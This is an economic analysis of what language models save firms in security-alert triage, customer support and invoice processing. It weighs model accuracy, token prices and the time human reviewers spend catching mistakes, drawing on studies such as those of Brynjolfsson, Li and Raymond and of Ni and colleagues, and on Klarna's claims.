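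That comes to $215,000 over the year. Connecting the model to the order system, training staff and maintaining the software cost, say, $100,000 a year, which leaves $115,000. If each uncaught mistake costs the firm $200 in refunds and lost customers, the model saves money only if there are fewer than 575 such mistakes a year.

That is about 0.6% of tickets. But the model gets 20,000 tickets wrong, so staff have to catch more than 97% of its mistakes. The margin depends on them doing this even though most drafts are fine and they are trying to finish each one in four minutes instead of ten.

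### Security alerts, with and without analysts

Casoria and colleagues applied their formula to a hypothetical security operations centre, a department that watches a company's computer systems for signs of attack. Analysts there decide whether an alert is real, investigate it and write up the result. The centre receives 1,000 alerts a day. Older software deals with most of them, and about 208 reach an analyst.

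They compared six deployments. In three, the centre pays a developer by the token, and in the other three it runs a model itself on rented chips. They set both *s* and *r* at 0.75, which means the analyst finishes the whole assisted attempt before realising that the answer is wrong. When *r* equals *s*, the saving is *a* − *s*, so a model saves money only if it is right more than 75% of the time.

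Nobody knows these numbers exactly, so Casoria and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each case. They varied accuracy, speed, workload and other inputs at random around their averages, with standard deviations of 5% to 35% of the average. The averages alone explain most of the results. The table below applies the formula to those averages. Every figure after accuracy is a share of what the analysts cost without a model. The last column assumes that a right answer takes no human time and that a wrong one takes only the normal time to redo.

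| Deployment | Accuracy | Labour saved | Cost of tokens or chips | Net saving | Net saving with full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by the token, high accuracy | 92% | 17% | 2% | 15% | 90% |
| Paid by the token, medium accuracy | 87% | 12% | under 1% | 12% | 87% |
| Paid by the token, low accuracy | 58% | −17% | 2% | −19% | 56% |
| Rented chips, high accuracy | 88% | 13% | 20% | −7% | 68% |
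| Rented chips, medium accuracy | 75% | 0% | 4% | −4% | 71% |
| Rented chips, low accuracy | 45% | −30% | 4% | −34% | 41% |

With analysts checking the answers, four of the six deployments lose money even before set-up costs. The other two make money only if set-up costs are low. In simulations where the inputs varied by 5%, the best models had at least an 80% chance of making a profit only if set-up costs, spread over three years, stayed below about 10% of the centre's operating cost. When the inputs varied by 25% or more, no deployment was reliably profitable.

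Making mistakes easier to spot, so that *r* fell to zero, raised the limit from about 10% to 20%, while full autonomy raised it to between 80% and 90%. Based on the study's wage figures, the analysts cost about $1.8 million a year, so full autonomy would let the centre spend about $1.5 million a year on set-up instead of $180,000.

This contrast comes largely from the choice of 0.75 for *s*. If an analyst still spends three-quarters of the usual time on every right answer, even a perfect model can't save more than 25%. Casoria and colleagues based the figure on security studies that found time savings of 22% to 30%, and several of those studies came from Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant for this work. (They also cite a 14% saving in customer support.)

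They may also have counted some errors twice. The studies timed people doing real tasks, so the time savings they found probably already include time lost to bad answers. Treating those figures as the savings from correct answers alone, and then subtracting for wrong ones, understates what the model saves. Lijo (2026) admits to the same mistake in an earlier proposal in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves. If the 25% already accounts for errors, the most accurate deployment saves 25% of labour instead of 17%, still far below the figures for full autonomy.

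The accuracy figures are also doubtful, because they come from mostly multiple-choice tests of security knowledge and developers have since replaced many of the models tested. Current models would probably score higher, but choosing the right option on a test is easier than investigating an alert. Casoria and colleagues also deliberately set the chip costs high by ignoring common ways of serving many requests at once.

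The figures for full autonomy assume that analysts spend no time reading the model's answers, yet still find and redo every wrong one. Casoria and colleagues know that this can't be right for a security centre, so they separately calculated how many missed attacks it could afford. A data breach in the United States costs $10.22 million on average, so the best deployment still breaks even if missed alerts cause no more than one breach about every seven years. At 92% accuracy, the model would mishandle around 17 alerts a day, or more than 40,000 over those seven years. Most would be harmless, but the deployment would lose money if more than one led to a breach.

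### Cheaper tokens

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a set of doctorate-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

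Other measures show much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a price index covering the whole range of models on sale, instead of following the cheapest model at each level. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant model quality fell by about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task. This does not refute the 13-fold figure, because Zhu's token counts per task come from a single measurement by the testing company Artificial Analysis in mid-2026 and cover few of the cheapest models that Epoch AI, Roodman's employer, used.

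The rate also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.2 a year on a harder one. Customers don't necessarily pay less overall, however. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the price of a model of given quality falls by 71% a year, but the average price that buyers pay per token falls by only 17%. Buyers have evidently been spending much of the difference on better models.

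For the support department, it hardly matters which estimate is right. A 13-fold fall would cut its fee from 5 cents per ticket to less than half a cent and save it about $4,600 a year. Raising the model's accuracy from 80% to 82% would save $8,000. Cutting the time spent on each right answer from four minutes to three would save $40,000. The fee could rise 24-fold, to $1.20 per ticket, before the project lost money, as long as staff caught every mistake.

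Firms therefore have good reason to pay for the more accurate model. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 20 attempts at each of eight small tasks that economists use to make people exert effort, such as adding numbers and decoding letters. The two best models got 82.5% right, at an average cost of less than $0.25 per 20 attempts, while a cheaper one got 78% right for $0.03. The more accurate models cost at most about a cent more per attempt. In the support department, an extra 4.5 percentage points of accuracy would be worth 18 cents per ticket.

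Accuracy also varied far more between tasks than between those models. The 23 models averaged 100% on addition but only 27% on counting zeros in a table. A manager who used a model's overall score as *a* could be badly wrong about the task the firm wants done. Belotti and colleagues counted answers that exceeded a length or time limit as wrong, so some of the low scores may reflect those limits.

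Fees matter more when a model does long tasks. An agent can easily use a hundred times as many tokens as a model that writes a single reply, and at $5 a ticket the support department would spend less by keeping its clerks. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath, 2025) points out that buyers can't fully control the bill, because the model determines how long its answers are. This may be why one in five respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said operating costs had limited their use of AI, even though a short reply costs almost nothing.

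Falling prices make some new uses worthwhile. For example, a firm might have a model check every recorded call for complaints, which no clerk had time to do. But where a person still checks each answer, that person's wages soon become nearly the whole cost, so a free model would save little more than a cheap one.

### What it takes to catch a mistake

The support department assumed that its clerks could check a draft in four minutes and still catch nearly everything. Lijo's paper offers a way to test that assumption. It uses a rule from search theory, under which the chance of finding a mistake within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find one.

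If the clerks need two minutes on average to find a mistake, four minutes of checking catches 86% of them. About 2,700 of the 20,000 wrong drafts reach customers, at a cost of $540,000, which turns the department's $115,000 gain into a loss of about $425,000. If the clerks need only one minute on average, they catch 98%. About 370 wrong drafts get through and cost $73,000, and the department still comes out $42,000 ahead. Whether the project saves money therefore depends on a one-minute difference in the average time it takes to find a mistake, and a firm is unlikely to have measured that time before it buys.

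More checking isn't always worth the time either. Lijo works out how long a sensible person would check a draft, given the consequences of missing a mistake. Suppose a mistake takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to sort out later if nobody catches it. Checking is worthwhile only if the model is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. Above that rate, a person who knows the error rate and checks for the ideal length of time always lets a mistake through in about 0.85% of drafts, however good the model is, because they check less as mistakes get rarer. A more accurate model therefore saves checking time without improving the finished work, until it is so accurate that nobody needs to check.

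Lijo's results depend on people finding mistakes at a steady rate, but a clerk who has approved 300 good drafts in a row won't read the next one very carefully. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI in high-risk work, warns that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors, so verifying a very accurate model can cost more than verifying a mediocre one. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that firms have to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as accuracy improves.

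Some tools make checking easier. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran four models on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting terms from fund documents and reconciling balances. A plain tool gave reviewers no way to tell which answers were doubtful, so they had to check all of them. When the tool also cited its sources and stated its confidence in each answer, reviewers could check just the 49% of answers with the lowest confidence and, in 17 of 20 cases, keep the remaining errors within 1%. Having the tool also check its own work reduced the share reviewers had to check to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool and kept errors within 1% in 16 cases.

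The saving of about half is probably optimistic. Four of Ahuja's six tasks used synthetic documents, which were cleaner than real ones. When the models summarised real filings, their reported confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If a model reports the same confidence for every answer, the reviewer has as much to check as if it reported none.

Large speed-ups shrink once the time spent checking the work is counted. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval test about 100 times faster than experts. As Lijo notes, OpenAI's own paper found that GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster, a time saving of 11% to 28%, after an expert had reviewed each answer and redone the failures. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their answers don't take less time to review. Review time would have limited GPT-5's speed-up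 to 3.6 times even if it had never made a mistake.

### The reward for removing the reviewer

Most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's time, so firms can save far more by cutting review than by finding a cheaper supplier. In the support department, a model that needed no checking would save another $1.60 per ticket on correct answers alone, which is 32 times its fee.

The department can't drop its reviewers at an accuracy of 80%, because 20,000 mistakes at $200 each would cost $4 million a year. If clerks review every answer and catch every mistake, the department saves $2.95 − $4*q* per ticket before set-up costs, where *q* is the share of tickets the model gets wrong. If it sends every answer unread, it saves $4.95 − $200*q*. So if models improve until *q* falls below about 1%, the department makes more money without review, even though up to 1,000 customers a year then receive a mistake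 that a clerk would have caught.

Language models start to save money on different tasks at different times. Using one to send a customer a copy of an invoice might save money early, because a mistake costs little, while using one to approve a large payment would do so much later, if at all. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models the organisation tested on tasks from its own work in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of an employee. Research work is harder than most clerical work, but the result suggests that even the best models still need someone to check them on demanding tasks.

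Firms that want to save money will pay for accuracy, and for citations and honest statements of confidence that shorten checking, so even a developer with no interest in safety has commercial reasons to provide them. The same firms will also pay for agents that can work unsupervised. Casoria and colleagues conclude that adoption pays off in security only as models take over most of the work, which amounts to advising firms to automate as soon as models are accurate enough.

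A firm may remove its reviewers too early because it overestimates the model. Lijo calculates that a worker who believes a model is ten times more reliable than it is can finish each task in the ten-hour example about 12 minutes sooner, but that the firm loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra mistakes. The manager sees the 12-minute saving at once, while the mistakes lead to complaints weeks later, perhaps at the expense of another department's budget.

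Using a second model as the reviewer doesn't necessarily solve this. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it was given the true error rate. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This was a small experiment with one model, but a firm that saves money by automating review needs to know the true error rate and give it to the reviewer.

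To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below the 0.85% in Lijo's example, a firm would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors. A department with 100,000 tickets can easily check that many. A small firm with a few hundred contracts a year would have to read most of them, and by then it would have saved very little.

The firm also counts only the costs it bears. If a mistake does $200 of damage but the customer absorbs $150 of it, for instance by giving up on a refund, the department loses only $50. The department then makes more money without reviewers once the model's error rate falls below about 4.3% of tickets, rather than below 1%. Legal liability can move some of that cost back to the firm and give it a reason to keep its reviewers longer.

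## Customer support: what firms tried and what they gained

A support department is an obvious place to try a language model. It keeps a written record of most conversations, which a developer can use for training, and it already times its staff, so a manager can soon tell whether they have sped up. Customers also tend to ask the same questions. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a large American software company where two topics (payroll and taxes, and account access) made up half of all support chats, and sixteen topics covered more than 90%.

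The study also cites industry estimates that 60% of support staff quit each year and that replacing each one costs American firms $10,000 to $20,000. At those rates, a firm spends an average of $6,000 to $12,000 a year to keep each position filled. A model that helps new staff learn the job faster can therefore save money even if it never resolves a case on its own.

### An assistant built on GPT-3

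The software company's 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. Sessions averaged about 40 minutes, and workers spent most of that time finding out what was wrong. An outside vendor built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-3 and trained it on past conversations labelled by outcome, giving extra weight to the best workers' conversations. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Workers could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it, and on average they followed 38% of them.

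Ignoring a bad suggestion takes a few seconds, so even GPT-3 was accurate enough to be useful. The assistant also made no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic.

The company ran a pilot with about 50 workers in August 2020 and introduced the assistant mainly between that autumn and the following winter, well over a year before ChatGPT. Within a typical team, the share of workers who had it rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. There was no famous chatbot to copy, so the company's demand probably didn't come from fear of being left behind. Its support conversations were slow and expensive, and it bought a tool that might shorten them.

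The rollout also bears on whether businesses would have bought language models without human feedback training. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the vendor trained its model further, using a method similar in spirit to OpenAI's for InstructGPT, so that it would favour empathetic replies and avoid unprofessional language. This supports Christiano's claim that others would have done this work once it was profitable, since a commercial vendor with one demanding customer had its own reasons to do this training.

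But the company bought cautiously, capping the number of users because the technology was costly and untested. The vendor also needed GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained at a time when Google and Meta were unwilling to spend as much on a single model. The case is good evidence that demand already existed in 2020, but it doesn't show who else would have met it.

### Fifteen percent, mostly from beginners

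Two employees of the vendor ran all the three-hour training sessions, so workers in the same team got the assistant at different times. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could therefore compare each worker's change in issues resolved per hour after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among workers who did not yet have it. They also adjusted for workers getting faster with experience.

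Managers chose who got the assistant first, and they seem to have favoured stronger workers. Those who got it had been resolving 2.0 issues an hour beforehand, against 1.7 for those who never did. Without correcting for differences between individuals, the assistant appears to raise output by 24%. Comparing each worker with their own past output reduces the estimate to 15%, a rise from 1.97 issues an hour to about 2.27. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems they solved and customers' satisfaction hardly changed.

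The gains differed greatly between beginners and experts. Output rose by 36% among the least skilled fifth of workers but did not change significantly among the most skilled fifth, who solved slightly fewer problems and left customers slightly less satisfied. New workers who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate that others took eight to ten months to reach.

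The most likely explanation is that the model passed on what the best workers already did. A beginner learns which question to ask first, but an expert gets back a version of their own advice and may send an adequate suggestion instead of thinking of a better one. Experts followed the suggestions more often over time, even though their work got slightly worse. If they stop inventing solutions, the vendor will also have fewer good examples to train later versions on.

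Some of the beginners' gains seem to have come from real learning. When the assistant crashed, workers who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. The improvement during crashes was largest among those who had followed its advice closely, and those who had usually ignored it showed none. Outages were rare, so these estimates are rough.

The assistant may also have kept people in their jobs. Among workers with less than six months' experience, attrition was about 10 percentage points lower for those who had the assistant, against a normal rate of 25%. The evidence for this is weaker than for output, because attrition can't be compared for the same worker before and after they got the assistant, and managers may have given it to people they expected to stay. A plausible reason for the lower attrition is that customers wrote more politely to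 workers who had the assistant and asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often, from a normal rate of about 6% of chats.

The company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work, according to the study's estimate. A company with thousands of support workers would find that saving useful, but it would still need most of those workers.

### Five seconds at Taobao

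A newer experiment found a much smaller effect on speed. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, where about 400,000 people a day ask for help after buying something. In January and February 2024, Alibaba gave an assistant to 2,895 support workers, chosen at random from 5,940 with less than a year in the job. The assistant ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, which were well ahead of GPT-3 but far behind what a firm can buy now. For each complaint, it suggested a diagnosis and a solution, and the worker could send either with one click.

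Workers with the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter, or about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes. The main reason is that identifying the problem took only 36 seconds, so even doing it instantly would have shortened the chat by less than 8%. Waiting for the customer to reply took up more than half of the average chat, and workers sometimes had to contact a seller or get approval for a refund, which suggested sentences do little to speed up.

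On an average day, workers also used the assistant's suggestions in only 29% of chats, and 18% of workers never used them at all. Ni and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of using the assistant by scaling up the effect of having access to it, according to how much access increased use. For workers who took it up, going from no use to using it in every chat would make diagnosis 28% faster and the whole chat 4% shorter. Even this 4% is about half the reduction in chat length at the American software company, where chats were long and diagnosis was the hard part.

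The best fifth of Taobao's workers did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. They handled several chats at once, and when they used the assistant they spent longer away in other chats, which left the customer waiting. Two studies in different countries, with different models, have found that an assistant harms the work of the best staff. A manager might sensibly give it to beginners rather than experts, though Alibaba gave it to everyone the day after the trial ended.

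### How a firm can tell whether support got worse

Giving Taobao's support staff the assistant raised average customer ratings by 0.04 on a five-point scale, or by 0.18 where workers used it. But the share of customers who returned with the same problem within three days stayed at 38%. The assistant made conversations more pleasant without solving more problems, which a firm would have missed if it looked only at ratings.

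Each of the usual measures can mislead. Customers rated only about 15% of Taobao's chats, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. Handling time falls when a worker solves the problem quickly, but also when the worker ends the chat too soon. Repeat contacts are harder to manipulate, but a customer who gives up on a refund won't contact the firm again, so the firm counts the case as a success.

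Comparisons are even harder when a model handles conversations alone, because it usually gets the easy ones. Suppose a model takes 70 easy queries out of 100 and satisfies 80% of those customers, while staff take the 30 hard ones and also satisfy 80%. The firm can truthfully report that its model satisfies customers as often as its staff do. But if staff would have satisfied 95% of the customers with easy queries, using the model has lowered overall satisfaction from about 90% to 80%.

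### Klarna's 700 workers

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made the most famous claim about AI in customer support. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant powered by OpenAI's models had held 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. According to the announcement, reprinted in FF News as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, and customers were as satisfied with it as with people. Klarna also said that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% and that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. It expected a $40 million improvement as a result (Fortune, 2024).

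These figures are at least consistent with one another. If each of 700 people works 160 hours a month, 2.3 million conversations come to about 20 an hour each. Taobao's staff handle two or three short chats at once and work at about that pace. Someone who spent 11 minutes on each chat, one at a time, could not, so the 11 minutes is best understood as the time the customer spent, much of it waiting. If conversations continued at the first month's rate for a year, $40 million would come to about $1.45 per conversation, a believable cost for a short chat with a person.

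The announcement frightened investors in call-centre companies. Shares in Teleperformance, one of the largest, fell sharply, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He said customers should always be able to reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes the company's remedy, a trial in which support workers log in from home and choose when they work, much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped these workers would eventually replace the "few thousand" outsourced workers Klarna still used.

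Klarna kept the assistant, although many people took this as an admission that it had failed. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring these freelance support workers. Siemiatkowski soon clarified that Klarna was not giving up on AI in support, according to March's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (2025). ITPro reported that AI had lowered the cost of support. In November 2026, the company opened a waiting list for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage, which it advertised in *From returns to restaurant bookings* (Klarna, 2026). This new product is for shoppers, so it is weak evidence of how many people now work in Klarna's support department, but Klarna is unlikely to have launched it if the company had lost faith in AI assistants.

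If the "few thousand" means 2,000 to 3,000 people, an assistant that took two-thirds of the chats had replaced only about a fifth to a quarter of the labour. The two figures are fifteen months apart, and the outsourced staff may have done other work, such as answering the telephone. Still, this is what one would expect if the assistant took the short, simple conversations and left people with the long ones. That could also explain why Klarna measured equal satisfaction in 2024 but complained of lower quality a year later, since the 2024 comparison was between different customers.

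### Sellers and buyers of support software

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, is a less useful case because it also sells AI agents that do support work. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, explained the need for a smaller support staff by saying "I need less heads" (Fortune, 2026). In September 2026, Salesforce gave a gentler account of AI's effect on outsourcing in the Philippines. *Salesforce says AI will reshape PH BPO jobs* (Calimag, 2026) reported that the company expected AI to automate repetitive work while employees moved to more complex and valuable tasks. Both accounts could be true, depending on how many complex tasks there are, but a seller has reason to stress savings to the firms that buy its product and better jobs to the people who will have to work with it.

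At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, an adviser giving a customer a discount code used to spend 10 minutes clicking through about 15 screens. Now the adviser types a request and the software does it, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). The 64% fall in handling time is far larger than either experiment found. Part of the difference may be that companies publicise their successes, and a before-and-after comparison can include the effects of other changes. But a larger saving is also to be expected because L'Oréal's tool took over the clicking, while Taobao's assistant suggested what to write, which was a small part of the job. Firms with worse internal software have more clicking to remove.

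L'Oréal could presumably have achieved this gain without a language model, by paying programmers years ago to put the discount code behind one button. Firms often don't do this because each such task is too small to justify its own project. An agent that can operate many old systems lets them automate hundreds of these tasks at once.

### Fewer call-centre jobs, except where there are more

Call centre employment should eventually fall if models do a large share of support work, and it has begun to. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

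In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office and administrative jobs. Since ChatGPT's release, it has stalled or declined while those other jobs have kept growing, so a general slump in office work doesn't seem to be the cause. This comparison can't separate the effect of language models from that of other changes specific to call centres, such as better apps and help pages. Total call-centre employment also kept rising for a year after ChatGPT's release. Even so, the timing roughly fits firms needing a year or two to test a model and let contracts run out.

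Call-centre companies expect much larger changes than a 5.3% fall in employment. Revelio Labs notes that TP (formerly Teleperformance) aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost-cutting. The chief executive of TaskUs, another large operator, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of support by 25% to 50%. These are targets and predictions from companies that want to reassure their investors.

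The Philippines, which handles much of the world's outsourced customer support, has kept hiring. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports industry association figures showing that employment in contact centres and related services rose from 1.62 million in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025. The association forecasts 1.73 million for 2026, and its president said the growth "counters the common notion" that AI displaces workers.

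It counters only the simplest version of that idea. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan notes that hiring might have been stronger without automation, and that firms can cut some jobs while adding others. If each worker handled 15% more cases and the number of cases grew by 19%, a call centre would still need about 3.5% more people. The Philippine industry once aimed for 2.5 million workers across all outsourced services by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks this is partly because the old target was too ambitious, requiring growth of nearly 10% a year. He adds that American proposals to discourage firms from moving call centres abroad may also be holding back hiring.

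Customer support jobs can grow in Manila while declining worldwide, particularly as the decline began in rich countries. AI may even have helped the Philippines. The assistant at the American software company made workers' English clearer and more idiomatic, and it helped those in the Philippines more than those in the United States. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that when language becomes easier to trade between countries, so does labour. An American firm that gives its offshore staff an AI assistant may need fewer people in Ohio without needing fewer overall. But moving a job from Ohio to Manila doesn't change the world total, so it can't explain why that total has fallen.

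Other industry reports also suggest that firms can use AI without cutting staff. Two-thirds of Philippine firms that export digital services told the World Bank they were actively implementing AI, but only a quarter had seen any shift in the structure of their jobs, according to Manila Bulletin (2025). DMG Consulting's *Will AI Help or Hurt Contact Center BPOs?* (2026) reports that, according to outsourcing companies, their clients had expected to need far fewer people in 2026 and 2027, but those reductions are not materialising. Outsourcing companies have an interest in this being true, but they also know how many people their clients are paying for.

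Revenue figures provide a rough check on output per worker. Philippine contact-centre revenue grew by 6.9% in 2025 and employment by about 4%, so revenue per worker rose by roughly 3%. If AI had raised output per worker by 15% across the industry in a single year, either revenue would have grown faster or prices would have dropped sharply. Firms have probably not yet achieved most of the possible gain, or clients have kept it by negotiating lower prices per case.

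### Which queries are worth automating

The two experiments let us estimate what an assistant is worth to a firm. Take a hypothetical support worker who costs $1,500 a month and works 160 hours. If the chats are long and technical, like those at the software company, the worker handles about 450 a month, and saving 12% of the worker's time is worth $180. Suppose the assistant makes 20 suggestions per chat, and each requires the model to read 3,000 tokens and write 100. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, that costs 14 cents per chat, or $63 a month. The time saved is therefore worth almost three times the cost of running the model.

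On short chats like Taobao's, the same person handles about 3,300 a month, and a saving of 1.1% is worth about $17. Two suggestions per chat would cost $46, so the firm would lose money unless it used a cheaper model or put a value on the better ratings. Alibaba has its own models and pays only for the computing. Helping people with short, simple queries is therefore barely worth doing, even though a model answers those queries best. The American study found a similar pattern within one company. The assistant shortened chats by about 10% on the most common topics, such as password resets, which workers already knew how to handle, and by 14% on moderately rare ones.

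Short queries become profitable when no person is involved. If Klarna's figures are right, each conversation that the assistant handled alone was worth about $1.45, while a model that wrote six replies at 0.9 cents each would cost about 5 cents. Automation would still have been profitable if Klarna had overstated the saving by half, or if its supplier had raised prices several times over. Demand looks most durable in this part of the support market. Klarna's behaviour supports the arithmetic, since it kept using the assistant despite complaining publicly about quality.

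Whether an assistant saves money depends on what its mistakes cost. If a wrong answer about a parcel only sends the customer to a human colleague, which costs, say, $10, a saving of $1.45 per conversation covers a mistake in about one conversation out of seven. If the mistake costs $200, because the assistant rejects a valid claim or makes a promise that the firm may have to honour, the saving covers only one in about 140. Order tracking, password resets and refunds within a fixed policy are profitable to automate, but handling a disputed charge or a customer about to close an account usually isn't.

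Firms don't need the best model on the market to get these results. The American company got its 15% gain with GPT-3, and Alibaba ran its assistant on models from a company not usually considered safety-motivated. The American company's vendor had far less choice in 2020, but by 2024 a large firm could meet its demand for support software without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

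## Finance, administration and procurement

Accounts departments were replacing clerical work with software long before anyone could buy a language model. Large firms and their main suppliers send each other orders and invoices as data in an agreed format, so nobody has to retype them. The software then follows fixed rules, such as scheduling the payment if the price and quantity on an invoice are within 2% of the order. For invoices on paper or in PDF files, firms bought scanning software that looks for the total where a particular supplier usually prints it. In the 2010s many added robotic process automation, scripts that click through a program's screens as a clerk would and copy figures from one system to another. Firms sent much of the remaining work to outsourcing companies in countries with lower wages.

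These tools work only on cases that someone has foreseen. A script fails when an update moves a button, and a scanning template fails when a supplier redesigns its invoice. No rule covers an email explaining that the driver took back eleven wet boxes and the supplier will sort it out next month. Accountants call such cases exceptions, and staff spend much of their time on them because the software already handles the rest. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists payment exceptions and invoice processing among the jobs that suit a language model, which can interpret free-text instructions and propose what to do. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes in its catalogue of agents for large firms one that resolves mismatches between invoices and deliveries and another that clears unexplained items from the ledger.

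A firm with good older software can therefore save less with a language model than one would expect from its number of invoices. A small firm whose bookkeeper types in every bill can save more on each invoice but has far fewer of them.

### One invoice, from inbox to payment

Suppose a manufacturer orders 500 valves at $40 each. The warehouse receives all 500 but rejects 30 as faulty, and the supplier emails an invoice for $20,000.

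A language model reads the email and its attachment and fills in the supplier's name, order number, quantity and price, whatever the layout. Ordinary software then does a three-way match, comparing the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what it accepted. The firm has accepted 470 valves and owes $18,800, so the bill is $1,200 too high.

An older system would stop there and put the invoice in a clerk's queue. The model can look for an explanation and find a message in which the supplier promised a credit for the faulty valves. It then drafts a reply asking for the credit note and proposes paying $18,800 now. A manager checks the documents, the draft and the proposed payment on one screen, then approves the reply and payment. This check takes two or three minutes, while a clerk might have spent fifteen finding the records and writing the email.

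Records can also change while the agent is working. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for agents, includes a task with six supplier invoices. During the task, the warehouse corrects a receipt to account for rejected units, and an invoice that would have matched no longer does. When the agent posts an invoice, the accounting system confirms only that it received the request, so the agent has to check the ledger to see whether the entry went through. An agent that skips this check could easily post the same invoice twice.

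A model has more chances to make a mistake on a long invoice. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that checked a 15-item invoice for $47,832.15 against a contract. It split the job into eight steps and had five agents do each one. All five agreed on the first six steps, but one added up a column wrongly on the seventh, so the system brought in four more, and eight of the nine agreed. The system found that the supplier had overcharged by $234.18 for maintenance. Repeating each step catches random errors, but it won't help if every agent misreads the contract in the same way.

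Finding overcharges with a language model may be worth more than saving clerks' time. Suppose a firm pays 50,000 invoices a year, averaging $4,000 each, for a total of $200 million. Its older software clears 70% of them, and clerks who cost $30 an hour spend 12 minutes on each of the other 15,000. That labour costs $90,000 a year, which is the most the firm could save by automating it. If a model found overcharges worth 0.1% of total payments that the clerks had been missing, the firm would gain $200,000. If the model let through wrong payments worth 0.05%, the firm would lose $100,000, more than the clerks cost.

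When an invoice checker misses a fault, it can cost the business the whole overcharge, while a false alarm wastes a few minutes. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build working agents, therefore scores an invoice checker on both the share of faulty invoices it catches and its overall accuracy, and weights the two equally.

A firm doesn't need a leading developer's best model for plain matching. In the reconciliation test from *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded every time, and so did an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. A version of Qwen less than half that size succeeded about 97% of the time.

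### What accountants gained

The best field evidence on accounting comes from Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. Working with a company that sells AI-based accounting software, they surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* explains that the software classifies transactions, summarises contracts and looks for anomalies in the books. About 10% of the accountants surveyed used AI every day, and another 10% had never tried it.

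*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's blog post, quotes the main results from the paper. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than non-users. Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, and more on talking to clients and checking work. AI users also closed the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. Accountants closed them about 21.6 days after the end of the month on average, so this would cut the wait by about a third.

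AI probably didn't cause the whole 55% difference. An accountant who saved three and a half hours a week and spent them all on extra clients could serve only about 10% more. AI may have sped up other tasks too, but much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between the accountants who chose to use it and those who didn't. A practice with many small, simple clients has more routine entries to automate and also serves more clients per accountant, with or without AI. The same doubt applies to the 7.5 days, since a well-run practice may close its books sooner and also be quicker to try new software.

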